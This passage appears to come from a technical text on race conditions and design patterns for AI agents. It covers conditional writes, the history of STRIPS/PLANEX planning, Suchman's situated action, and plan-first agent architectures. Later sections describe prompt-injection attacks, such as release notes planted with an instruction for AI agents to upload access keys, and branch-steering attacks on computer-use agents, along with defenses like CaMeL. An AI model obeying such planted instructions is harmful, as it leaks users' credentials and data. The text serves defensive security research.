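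About 0.13 seconds pass between the final check of the record and the action. An attacker who changes the page at a chosen moment succeeds only if that moment falls within this gap. If the model's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the gap lasts w seconds, the probability of success is at most w/(b − a). For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, that is 0.13/5, or 2.6 percent. In trials by Jiang and colleagues, the attack succeeded 2 times in 1,000 with a fixed moment and 3 times in 1,000 with a random one.

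False alarms are probably the larger drawback. Many pages constantly refresh advertisements or update small widgets, and any such change can cancel a valid action. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't measure it. Their test counted faults, not completed tasks, so a guard that cancelled every action would have scored just as well. The monitor also tracks only the page. If an item sells out on the server and the page doesn't update, the monitor records nothing.

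A harness can also correct the pending action instead of cancelling it. Chen and Wang's system keeps observing the screen while the model works, then replaces an outdated click position or typed code just before sending the action. They compared this with keeping the original action and with rerunning the model on a newer screenshot. When the target balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click hit every time, but rerunning the model missed every time because the balloon kept drifting during the extra call. At 4 pixels per second, both methods missed every time, while the corrected click always hit. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed still, rerunning the model succeeded in 99 of 100 trials.

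A correction takes about a thousandth of a second, but it relies on code written for the particular task. It also cannot help when the right action has changed, as when a trading signal reverses. The model then has to decide again, despite the delay.

### Stable references

In the file-system case, the program can avoid using the path twice by opening the file first and then checking it through its *file descriptor*, a number that refers to the open file and not to its path. If somebody then replaces the path with a link, the descriptor still refers to the original file. An agent can apply the same idea in a browser by selecting a page element instead of a screen position.

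A stable reference ensures only that it keeps pointing to the same object. Another process can still change the contents of an open file, and a website can change the price beside a button. The reference may also be wrong from the start, as the volume ID was in the PocketOS deletion.

### Conditional writes

A conditional write goes through only if a stated condition still holds at the moment of writing. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of an agent that wants to promote a data snapshot, which here means marking it as the one to use. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, has not yet been promoted, and is at version 17. Every write to the record raises the version by one. In simplified form, the harness sends the database this instruction:

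`UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true, version = 18 WHERE id = 42 AND version = 17`

If the record is still at version 17, the database promotes the snapshot and sets the version to 18. If the snapshot has failed a later validation, the record is already at version 18, so the instruction changes nothing. The database reports to the harness that it updated zero rows, and the agent has to read the record again. If two agents both read version 17, only one of them can succeed. Web services can offer the same protection through the `If-Match` request header, and the cluster manager Kubernetes through the `resourceVersion` field.

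A harmless change also raises the version and so blocks the write. To avoid this, the instruction can check the relevant fields instead: `WHERE id = 42 AND validation = 'passed' AND promoted = false`.

| Change before the write | Version check | Check of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Somebody adds an audit entry, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Allows |
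| Somebody adds a note elsewhere, version stays 17 | Allows | Allows |

Zheng and colleagues compared these guards on a PostgreSQL database, using sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation and forcing a competing change between looking and acting. Unguarded writes did harm in every trial where the change was a harmful one, or 45.5 percent of all trials. Both guards prevented all of this harm. After 1,600 harmless changes, the version check still blocked the write 80 percent of the time, while the check of the facts never did.

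But a check of the facts covers only the facts that its designer listed. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside that list, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and the check missed all five. The version check stopped three of them, because those changes had raised the record's version, but missed the other two, in which the relevant change was in another table. So although the version check raises false alarms, it also gives some protection against conditions that the designer did not list.

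The guard works as described when the harness stores the version number as it serves the read, but a model that has to copy the number into its request may copy it wrongly. If the model was shown 17 but writes 18, and a competing change has just moved the record to 18, the guard will accept a harmful write. When the model supplied the number, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the harness stored it. Most of these unsafe writes came from one small model, Phi-4-mini, which gave the wrong version in 43.7 percent of its proposals. The other two models in that comparison rarely made the mistake.

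An agent may also retry a harmful action after a guard blocks it. When the harness reported only that the version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried after 48.2 percent of blocks. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried after 1.6 percent.

Conditional writes are hardest to use when the relevant facts sit in separate systems. In Lyu and colleagues' refund example, the order may be in one system and the refund limit in another. They validated a refund, lowered the limit, and then attempted a write conditional only on the order's version. All 100 repetitions went through because the order hadn't changed. When the write also checked the refund policy's version, all 100 failed. The test used one scheduled sequence of events, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real systems. Checking both versions also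 required a single operation that could check both records, which may not exist if two companies run the two services. The alternative is to reserve or lock the refund limit until the refund is complete, but then other work that needs to change the limit has to wait.

### Merging check and use

A conditional write combines the check and the use in one operation, and some ordinary commands do the same. Suppose two agents must not work in a folder at the same time. If each looks for a directory called `lock` and then creates it with `mkdir -p lock`, both can find it missing and proceed. Plain `mkdir lock` creates the directory or fails if the name is taken, so only one agent can succeed.

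Fusing two tool calls into one is a weaker safeguard. It removes the model's thinking time between the calls, but another process can still act in the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the underlying service treats both calls as one operation. The model also can't read the first result before the second call runs, so any reason to stop has to be written into the fused tool in advance.

Jiang and colleagues propose an operation that current browsers lack, in which an agent submits a click with a precondition, such as the identity or position of the target. The browser would carry out the click only if the precondition still held, and would otherwise return an error so the agent could look again.

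### Dry runs

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. For example, `find logs -mtime +30` lists the files that the same command would delete with `-delete` at the end. If a user reads the list in the morning and approves the deletion in the afternoon, another file may have passed the thirty-day limit by then, and the command will delete it even though it was not on the list.

The dry run is a check, and time spent waiting for approval adds to the gap between that check and the command. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which software read a record, checked the conditions, and then wrote unconditionally. When they forced a competing change between the check and the write, the result was as harmful as with no check. When competing changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2 percent of attempts led to unsafe writes, because the write followed the check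 almost immediately. Direct writes, based on what the agent had read 0.3 seconds earlier, were unsafe in as many as 66 percent of attempts. A dry run just before the command can therefore remove most of the accidental risk, but an approval from hours earlier gives much less assurance.

One remedy is to save the approved list and delete only the files on it. This protects files with new names, but a program may have replaced a listed file with a new one of the same name. The harness can guard against this by storing a hash of each file's contents with the list and checking it before deletion, although a file could still change in the short gap between the check and the deletion.

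## Two models of action: carrying out a plan and responding to a situation

Preconditions, which a guard can check just before an action, come from early research on robot planning. In the late 1960s, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built a mobile robot that pushed large boxes between rooms. Its software worked out a sequence of actions in advance and then carried it out. In the 1980s, critics of this approach argued that people decide what to do based partly on a plan and partly on the situation.

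### The planning model

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a robot's planning program, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. The program starts with a *world model*, a set of logical statements about the current situation. The user gives it a goal, also a logical statement, and STRIPS looks for a sequence of *operators* that turns the world model into one from which the goal follows.

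An operator describes an action in three parts:

- **The precondition** is a statement that must follow from the model before the operator applies.
- **The delete list** contains statements that may no longer be true afterwards.
- **The add list** contains statements that the action makes true.

For example, the operator push(k, m, n) describes the robot pushing an object k from place m to place n. Its precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. The operator deletes the statements that they are at m and adds statements that they are at n.

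The command `mv report.txt archive` can be written the same way, but each of its three outcomes needs its own operator because a STRIPS operator has only one pair of lists. In the table, FILE(p, c) means the path p names a file with contents c, DIR(p) means p names a directory, and UNUSED(p) means nothing has that name.

| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move into | FILE(report.txt, c), DIR(archive) | FILE(report.txt, c), UNUSED(archive/report.txt), FILE(archive/report.txt, $) | FILE(archive/report.txt, c), UNUSED(report.txt) |
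| Rename | FILE(report.txt, c), UNUSED(archive) | FILE(report.txt, c), UNUSED(archive) | FILE(archive, c), UNUSED(report.txt) |
| Overwrite | FILE(report.txt, c), FILE(archive, d) | FILE(report.txt, c), FILE(archive, d) | FILE(archive, c), UNUSED(report.txt) |

The dollar sign is STRIPS's own notation for "any value". Here it deletes whatever the model said about an earlier file called `archive/report.txt`.

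Suppose the goal is to have the report at `archive/report.txt`, and nothing called `archive` exists yet. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the model and fails, so it looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue. It finds "move into", which requires DIR(archive). The model doesn't contain DIR(archive), so that becomes a subgoal. An operator for `mkdir archive` would add it and requires only UNUSED(archive), which is true. So the plan is `mkdir archive`, followed by `mv report.txt archive`. This method of working back from what is missing comes from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver.

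Fikes and Nilsson distinguish an operator, which changes the planner's model, from the *action routine* that moves the robot. The distinction matters for `mv` because all three operators correspond to the same typed command. The planner chooses an operator based on its model, but the command's effect depends on the real state. If the model wrongly lists `archive` as a directory, STRIPS can produce a valid proof from that model that the plan will file the report, but the command will still overwrite last year's archive.

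### The frame problem

Filing a report doesn't change the contents of `notes.txt`. A person takes this for granted, but a program that reasons only by logical deduction needs it as a premise.

An earlier planner by Cordell Green, also at SRI, attached every statement to a particular state, so knowing that a box was at place b in one state implied nothing about where it was in the next. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), an earlier technical note, explains that Green's system needed a separate rule that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and might have to apply it after every movement in a plan. With 50 operators and 200 kinds of fact, and most operators not affecting most kinds of fact, such a system would need nearly 10,000 rules about what stays the same. The *frame problem* is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

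By convention, a STRIPS operator names only the relations it affects, and the program carries every other statement over to the new model. Nilsson and Fikes expected this to reduce the search effort drastically, since most of the model stays the same at each step.

The convention can fail for statements inferred from other statements. If the model contains the positions of two boxes, the program may infer that they are next to each other and store that too. After the robot pushes one of them away, the stored inference is false, but the operator for pushing may not mention it. STRIPS therefore requires each inferred statement to be stored with the basic statements it was derived from, so that the program can check whether they still hold. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, call their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and note that a satisfactory formal account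 took many years.

STRIPS also assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took effectively no time, and that nothing changed except through the planned actions. The last assumption removes w_t, the events that the agent did not cause, from the notation for an agent's run. Such a model cannot represent a backup script that replaces `archive` between two commands. The STRIPS convention makes it practical to write down that everything else stays the same, but it gives the planner no evidence that this is what happened.

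### The qualification problem

The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged, while the *qualification problem*, named by the computer scientist John McCarthy, concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and mustn't leak, and the list of requirements can be extended indefinitely.

The "move into" operator has two preconditions, but the real `mv` command has many more. It fails if the agent has no permission to write to the directory, if the disk is read-only, or if `archive/report.txt` is itself a directory. If `archive` is on another disk, that disk needs enough free space. Some users set up their shells so that `mv` asks for confirmation before it replaces a file, and the command may then wait indefinitely because nobody is there to answer.

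A designer can add these conditions to the operator after thinking of them, but has no way to tell when the list is complete. Each added condition is also one more thing the planner must prove before using the operator. In practice, the planner has to assume that any obstacle its designer left out is absent. The check of the facts in Zheng and colleagues' database tests had the same weakness.

### Monitoring a plan

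Planning researchers recognized early that a plan could fail in this way. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (Munson, 1971) argues that if a robot's software cannot fully model its surroundings, the robot must monitor whether its plan is succeeding. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) suggests that the field might one day call its existing plans "simple", because they were fixed sequences in which one robot pursued one goal in a static environment. Fikes and Nilsson also recall that the real robot they worked with often ended up in a different state from the one the planner expected.

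They addressed this with a second program, PLANEX, which supervises the execution of a plan. For each point in the plan, PLANEX works out which statements must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. This set of statements is called a *kernel*. PLANEX computes the kernels backwards from the end of the plan. The last kernel contains the statements that prove the goal. Each earlier kernel contains the preconditions of the next action, plus any statements in the following kernel that the action won't make true.

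For the two-step filing plan, the kernels are as follows:

| Kernel | What must be true | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | FILE(archive/report.txt, c) | Stop, because the goal is met |
| 2 | FILE(report.txt, c), DIR(archive) | Run `mv report.txt archive` |
| 1 | FILE(report.txt, c), UNUSED(archive) | Run `mkdir archive` |
| None | None of the above | Make a new plan |

After every action, PLANEX starts at the top of this list and stops at the first kernel it can prove. If a colleague has already created the directory, PLANEX skips to `mv`. If somebody removes the directory after `mkdir` has run, kernel 2 fails but kernel 1 is true again, so PLANEX repeats `mkdir`. If `archive` is an ordinary file, no kernel is true and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan. Changes to the rest of the disk don't affect the plan, because the kernels contain no conditions about it.

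Kernels in a longer plan share many statements. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) uses a *triangle table* to store these statements. The table has a row for what each action needs and a column for what each action supplies to later ones. PLANEX can then test each shared statement once instead of once per kernel.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) works through a hypothetical scenario in which a robot has to bring three boxes together. The robot's world model doesn't show that box 1 is already beside box 2 or that a fifth box stands in the way, and it lists a closed door as open. STRIPS produces a plan in which the robot goes to box 1, pushes it to box 2, goes into the next room, finds box 3, and pushes it back through the door to box 2.

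On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into the unknown box, takes a picture and adds the box to the model. The same kernel still holds, so PLANEX repeats the action by a different route. The robot then detects that box 1 isn't where the model placed it, takes another picture and corrects the position. Since the model now shows boxes 1 and 2 side by side, PLANEX skips the first push. When the robot reaches the closed door, no kernel holds, so STRIPS plans a route through a third room. The robot fetches box 3 by that route and returns to the last step of the original plan.

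The 1972 version also left some choices open until execution. A plan made for one particular box is stored with variables in place of the names that don't matter. In an imaginary example from Fikes and colleagues, a robot must push a box to a window and climb on it to close the window. If another box is already there, PLANEX can use it instead, because the plan requires only a suitable box under the window and PLANEX doesn't pick a particular one until the robot gets there.

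PLANEX could correct some of the planner's mistakes. In one of Fikes and Nilsson's examples from 1971, the robot has to turn on a light switch that is too high to reach. STRIPS planned for it to walk to a box, climb on, climb off, push the box to the switch, and climb on again. Under the kernel rule, a robot standing beside the box already meets the conditions for pushing it, so PLANEX would skip the first climb.

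Fikes and colleagues acknowledged that many of these problems would disappear if the system made a whole new plan after every step, but they rejected this because it would take too much computing time. In their experiments, STRIPS took about 2 minutes to find a four-step plan without reusing stored plans, and about 12 minutes to find a seven-step one, so a robot that made a new plan each time a box moved would have spent most of its time waiting.

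However, PLANEX checked the model of the world, not the world itself. According to Fikes and Nilsson's retrospective, it assumed that sensor readings were correct, and it didn't take another reading when it lacked the information to decide whether a statement was true. Someone also had to choose the statements in advance. For example, a kernel couldn't include a statement about whether a box was fragile unless an operator did.

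### Plans as resources for action

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman challenged the use of planning both to explain how people act and to design machines that interact with them. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where she worked, published her argument as a report in 1985. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* followed in 1987. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* reprints the book with a commentary and new chapters.

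**A plan leaves out most of the circumstances in which somebody will use it, which makes it useful.** She compares it to a map, which is useful for the same reason. A mapmaker can omit most of the landscape because the traveller will be able to see it.

Anyone using a plan has to match it to the circumstances at the time. A traveller has to work out which lane the thin line on the map represents, and that the stream has dried up since the survey. A clerk told to "file last month's report in the archive" has to decide which of two drafts is the report.

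An agent carrying out a plan has to match the plan's steps to its current situation, and the plan doesn't contain this matching. Similarly, a traveller can't work out where they are from a map alone. Instructions for reading the map may help, but the traveller has to apply those to the landscape too.

**A plan therefore doesn't determine the action.** When we say that people acted according to a plan, we mean that they acted purposefully. We still have to explain how they fitted the plan to their circumstances.

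She accepts that people make plans and that plans make a difference to what they do, though some readers have supposed that her conclusion goes further. In one of her examples, a canoeist above a set of rapids studies the water and plans to keep left, then cut between two rocks. The plan helps the canoeist enter the rapids in a good position, but getting through them takes skill and constant response to the water. The plan is a resource for the action, and it would be a resource again if the canoeist later described the run to a friend.

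Suchman rejects the idea that the parts of a plan correspond to the parts of the action, as the balls and rods of a molecular model correspond to atoms and bonds. She applies the term "situated action" to all action, planned or unplanned, because all action takes place in particular circumstances. In the later edition, she summarizes the problem as one of instructions that presuppose forms of action which they "cannot fully specify". A plan therefore works only for somebody who can already do a good deal without it.

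The argument is convincing against a theory in which the plan alone produces the behaviour. It is weaker against PLANEX, which chose each step by comparing its plan with its latest information. Even in the unsupervised plan, "Go to box 1" did not specify a route, and the action routine worked one out when the robot set off. A defender of planning can reply that matching a plan to the circumstances is just more computation, and that the theory needs a second component rather than a different foundation.

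### The photocopier

Suchman's evidence came from a large photocopier. Xerox advertised it with a figure in a white lab coat and the message that users only had to press the green button. Customers complained that it was too complicated, and a group of customer service managers asked PARC for help. Suchman had one installed there and filmed her colleagues trying to use it. Even the scientists and engineers among them had trouble. She concluded that they struggled because the machine was unfamiliar, not because they lacked technical ability, and that users would still have to make sense of the instructions however much these were improved.

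Meanwhile, other researchers at PARC were using the planning model to build a computerized help system that would act like an expert adviser for the copier. The program asked users what kind of copies they wanted, selected a plan for that job, and displayed the steps. When a sensor or button signalled a change in the machine's state, the program treated the change as the user's response and moved to the matching point in its plan.

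To see why this caused trouble, she looked at how people handle misunderstandings in ordinary conversation. They happen constantly, but people usually notice and correct them within a turn or two. When a doctor asks about palpitations and the patient replies that his feet swell sometimes, the doctor realizes that the patient doesn't know the word and explains it. The doctor can do this only because the reply reveals the misunderstanding.

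People also readily find meaning in a reply. In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, students asked a supposed counsellor about their personal problems and received "yes" or "no" at random. They found sensible advice in the answers, and when one answer contradicted another, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more or changed his mind. Users of the copier were likely to treat its messages in the same way, as comments on what they had just done.

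The help system had no comparable information about them. In the films, people worked in pairs, read the instructions aloud, argued about what they meant, pointed at the wrong part and then corrected themselves. The machine registered none of this. According to Suchman, users communicated with it only through actions that changed its state. She arranged her transcripts in columns to show what each side had access to. The users' columns separated what the machine could detect from what it could not, and the machine's columns separated what the users could see from the designer's reasons for it.

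The program used the designer's plan to fill in what its sensors could not detect. Suppose a sensor detects that the copier's cover is closed. The signal is the same whether the page underneath is the right way round or upside down, and the program, following the plan, treats it as a successful step. It then displays the next instruction, which the users take as confirmation that all is well. If the page is upside down, they may not discover the mistake until the copies come out, many steps later. Conversation analysts call this a *garden path*, a misunderstanding that nobody notices when it happens.

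Users can also make the opposite mistake. To copy several pages of a bound book, a user has to place each page on the glass separately, so the machine displays the same instruction again. When a person repeats an instruction, it often means that the listener got it wrong. Users could therefore conclude that they had failed when they had done what the program expected.

The study is good evidence of how such breakdowns happen, because readers can trace each one through the recordings and the columns. It doesn't measure how common they are. Suchman describes it as a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry and a close study of people following instructions, not of copying during an ordinary working day. The help system also had both a fixed plan and very few sensors, so some of the breakdowns might not have happened if the same planner had been able to see the page.

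### Plans as advice

Philip Agre and David Chapman, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi chose each move according to the current situation in the game, without making plans or keeping a detailed map of the screen. It used descriptions such as "the bee I am chasing", which referred to whichever bee the penguin was chasing at the time.

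*What Are Plans For?* (Agre and Chapman, 1990) distinguishes two views of plans. A plan can be seen as a program to be carried out mechanically, or as a form of communication, like directions to a house. "Take the second left after the church" doesn't specify whether an alley counts as a left. The person following the directions has to decide, and will briefly ignore the directions if a car is coming. Agre and Chapman argue that plans help an agent in this second way, as advice it has to interpret alongside everything else it can observe.

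Their account draws on Suchman's and resembles it, but adds that an agent using a plan as advice must already be able to act sensibly on its own, since the advice only influences choices the agent is making anyway. If the agent instead runs the plan as a program, it can be quite simple, because the planner has done the thinking. Chapman later built Sonja, a program that played another video game and could take instructions from a human adviser while it played, so the idea was practicable at least in a small artificial world.

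### The symbol-processing reply

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon responded in *Situated Action* (1993), published in *Cognitive Science*. Simon had helped create the General Problem Solver, whose search method STRIPS adopted. Vera and Simon understood the situated-action view to be that planning and internal representation have little to do with everyday activity, and that symbol-processing theories cannot explain such activity.

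Vera and Simon's reply depends on defining a symbol broadly, as any pattern that stands for something. By their definition, a symbol system stores such patterns, changes them by rules, and exchanges information with its surroundings. It does not need a complete plan or a detailed model of the world. Pengi therefore counts as a symbol system, because it has an internal pattern that stands for the bee it is chasing, and that pattern affects its next move. Vera and Simon concluded that the programs offered as alternatives to symbol processing were examples of it. They also pointed to other symbolic programs that coped with fast-changing tasks, and doubted that systems with as little internal representation as Pengi would ever manage complex tasks.

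Vera and Simon's reply is effective against anyone who claims that responding to a situation rules out internal representation. Suchman did not claim this, and her answer in the same issue objected to being read this way. She argued that Vera and Simon had grouped writers with different aims into a single position, then judged it as a rival theory of what happens inside the head. Her own subject was how people produce plans and other representations and use them in practical activity. Calling the whole process symbolic does not explain how they do this.

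### Mechanism and explanation

Some of these disagreements are about mechanism, and people can settle them by building and testing systems. One is how much an agent should decide in advance. PLANEX kept its old plan wherever it could because making a new one took minutes, so a faster planner would weaken the reason for keeping it. Another is how much a machine needs to observe. A camera over the photocopier's glass would have detected an upside-down page, whatever one thinks about the nature of plans. Vera and Simon's doubt about Pengi could also be tested by building a larger program on the same principles and seeing whether it copes with complex tasks.

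Other disagreements are about what counts as an explanation. Pengi would make the same moves in the game whether or not we call its description of the bee a symbol. Vera and Simon's definition is so broad that it is hard to imagine a successful agent they wouldn't count as a symbol system, so another successful program is weak evidence for their view. People can disagree in the same way about whether someone "followed a plan". Two observers could agree about everything the canoeist did and still disagree about whether the decision to keep left explains it.

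PLANEX shows that the two positions are less opposed than the exchange suggests. In Fikes's scenario, the plan includes pushing box 1 to box 2, but the robot never does it. As Suchman would expect, the plan alone does not determine what the robot does. The plan, the corrected world model and the kernel rule together determine which step comes next, and all three consist of symbols, as Vera and Simon would expect.

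Suchman disagreed with Vera and Simon about whether designers can specify in advance how an agent should fit a plan to its circumstances. She regarded this as intractable for systems that depend on fixing the meaning of their instructions beforehand. The difficulty resembles the qualification problem, but it concerns what the plan's words refer to as well as which conditions must hold. Vera and Simon saw no such limit in principle. The photocopier and the programs that succeed in a video game or a set of seven rooms can't settle the disagreement. The photocopier had too few sensors, and the programs' designers had already chosen which bees, boxes and doors the programs would need to recognize.

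## How plan-first and step-by-step software agents differ

STRIPS took minutes to produce a plan, whereas a language model can choose a new action every few seconds, so the designer of a software agent can fix many of its actions in advance or almost none. Computing time still affects that choice somewhat, but much of the recent argument for fixing a plan is about security.

### Four designs

The agent loop described at the start, in which the model chooses each action after seeing the latest result, goes back to *ReAct* (2022). ReAct expands the agent's set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. At each step the model can either act on the environment or write a thought, which doesn't change the environment but is added to the history the model reads next. Agents still use this loop, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024)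 disputes that mixing thoughts with actions caused the reported gains, and attributes them to example tasks in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks.

A *plan-then-execute* agent writes its whole list of actions before taking any of them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant plans two tool calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email the boss, and leaves the body of the email blank. The model fills in the body after the calendar arrives, but the two calls and the recipient don't change.

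A replanning agent also starts with a list but can change it. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes one that runs as follows:

1. A planner writes a numbered list of steps.
2. A small ReAct agent carries out the current step.
3. A replanner reads the result and rewrites the remaining steps, leaving the completed ones alone.
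4. The cycle repeats until the plan is finished or the agent has taken 15 steps.

A cheaper version calls the replanner only when a step fails, but it then misses any failure that produces no error.

In the last design, the model writes a program that branches on the state, and ordinary software runs it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent of this kind for desktop tasks. The planner has no access to the screen. Its program uses a separate vision model to read the screen, checks a condition such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and follows the branch that the planner wrote for that result.

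The table orders the designs by how much they settle before the agent sees the environment. The symbol u stands for the user's request and the tool descriptions, p stands for the plan, and the other symbols have the same meanings as before.

| Design | Action at step t | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | a_t = π(h_t, z_t) | Only the request and the tools |
| Replanning | a_t follows the current p, which the model can rewrite from h_t | A first draft of the steps |
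| Branching program | p = π(u, z_0), then a_t = p(o_0, …, o_t) | Every possible action, and the tests that choose between them |
| Fixed list | p = π(u, z_0), then a_t = p_t | Every action and its order, though some arguments may be blank |

A program with a suitable branch for every possible series of observations could do whatever a step-by-step agent does, but in practice the planner can foresee only some of those series.

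### Updating a library while a colleague works

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a library called `chartlib` from version 1.4 to 2.0 in a Python project, run the tests, and put the change on the shared main branch. The user mentions that `requirements.txt` contains the line `chartlib==1.4`. A plan-first agent writes six commands:

```
git pull
sed -i 's/chartlib==1.4/chartlib==2.0/' requirements.txt
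pip install -r requirements.txt
pytest
git commit -am "Update chartlib to 2.0"
git push
```

A plan-first agent might write a list of commands that fetch the latest code, change the version number, install the library, run the tests, save the change and send it to the server. If nobody else changes the project and the tests pass, the plan works with a single call to the model. A step-by-step agent would need at least seven calls to do the same.

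Now suppose a colleague corrects a typo in the documentation and pushes the correction while the agent's tests are running. The server treats the agent's `git push` as a conditional write and rejects it, because the main branch contains a commit that the agent's copy lacks. The plan-first agent has no further commands, so it stops with the update saved locally and the task unfinished. A step-by-step agent can read the error, merge the correction, run the tests again and push. It can also run `git push --force`, which would remove the colleague's commit from the main branch if the server allows it. The plan-first agent cannot make that mistake because the command is not in its plan.

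The failure is worse if the colleague rewrites the line as `chartlib>=1.4,<2` after the planner has finished but before `git pull` runs. The `sed` command finds nothing to replace and reports no error. If version 1.4 is already installed, `pip` keeps it and the tests pass. `git commit` then fails because there is nothing to commit, and `git push` reports that everything is up to date. An executor that ignores the failed commit reaches the end of the plan with the tests passing and the old version of the library still installed.

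The step-by-step agent would probably open the file, find the new line and edit it. It is less clear whether it should. The colleague may have added `<2` because version 2.0 breaks something, and that reason may not be recorded in the file.

A replanning agent would recover from the refused push because the push produces an error. The `sed` command produces no error, so the agent would catch that problem only if it checked the file afterwards. A branching program can include that check and a branch for the refused push. But if the colleague has moved the list of libraries to a different file, the best the program can do is stop, unless its author planned for that too.

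### The security case for a fixed plan

Text that an agent reads can also contain instructions. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in a web page, file or message in the hope that the model will obey it. Suppose the release notes for `chartlib` 2.0 contain a planted line telling AI agents to upload the project's access keys. A step-by-step agent that opens the notes receives this line in the same input as the user's request and may follow it. The six-command plan contains no upload, and no model reads anything after the plan is written. (Malicious code inside the package could still run during installation, but that attack works on people too.)

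Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their design patterns on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) gives the same argument for writing the plan before any outside data arrive and keeping it unchanged.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies the idea in CaMeL, a system that uses two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program. A quarantined model, which cannot call tools, handles jobs such as summarizing an email. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call. For example, a policy can forbid sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read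 it.

The result is *control-flow integrity*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this for agents to mean that a program that depends only on trusted information confines everything the agent does. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but cannot add a branch.

The guarantee depends on keeping untrusted text out of the request. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents so that one included a summary of database records in its instructions to another. The receiving agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so text planted in the database changed the program it wrote, even though each agent followed its own plan correctly. Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels.

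### What data can still change

Even within one agent, a fixed plan leaves some details to be filled in from data. In the schedule example, text planted in the calendar cannot add a third tool call, but it can change what the email tells the boss. Planted text can do more when the plan uses general-purpose commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a plan limited to `find` and `mv` could still move sensitive files to a public drive if planted text influences the files and destination the model fills in.

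Branches create a similar problem. Foerster and colleagues show that a misleading page can make the vision model report a false condition, which sends the program down a branch that suits the attacker. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that a branching plan alone protected little better than a step-by-step loop against attacks designed for this weakness. Having the planner also fix which destinations and values each branch may use blocked every attack in their benchmark and kept 97 percent of the planned agent's performance on ordinary tasks. This defense can restrict only what appears in a web request or a named tool call, so it couldn't enforce a price limit if the checkout request contained item numbers but no price.

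Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. If the release notes list twelve functions renamed in version 2.0, the agent has to edit the project's code based on text written by an outsider. A planner that expected renamed functions could write a loop that passes each one to a quarantined model. If it didn't expect them, the tests fail and the plan has no step for fixing the code.

### What the security costs

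Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's loss of performance on AgentDojo comparatively modest. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a larger loss. In its adapted run of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. It completed 59 with SecureClaw and 59 with another defence, Progent. A competitor's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best, and these figures don't show how many tasks the agent would have completed with no defence.

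Desktop tasks allow a direct comparison of agents with and without the plan-first design, but they require much longer plans with more branches. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL plans averaged 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks, while their own plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, averaged 213 lines and 40 branches. About half of each OSWorld plan went unused in any one run.

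Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the 339 OSWorld tasks that software could grade when it worked step by step, with at most 15 steps per task. When it carried out branching plans instead, it solved 31 of those 109 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to planning because it includes only tasks that the step-by-step agent had already solved, and that agent would probably have failed some of them on a second run.

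Foerster and colleagues report that planning improved the performance of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, by up to 19 percent. In that comparison, the planned agent had three attempts, while the unplanned agent appears to have had only one. On first attempts, the planned agent solved 51 of the 339 tasks and the unplanned agent solved 60.

Zingrillo and colleagues compared the designs more evenly, on 361 tasks with up to five attempts for each. Their planned agent also had the restrictions on each branch.

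| Model that operates the computer | Step by step | Branching plan | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-5 | 51.0% | 38.8% | Sonnet-5 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% | kimi-k2.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 36.8% | GPT-5 |

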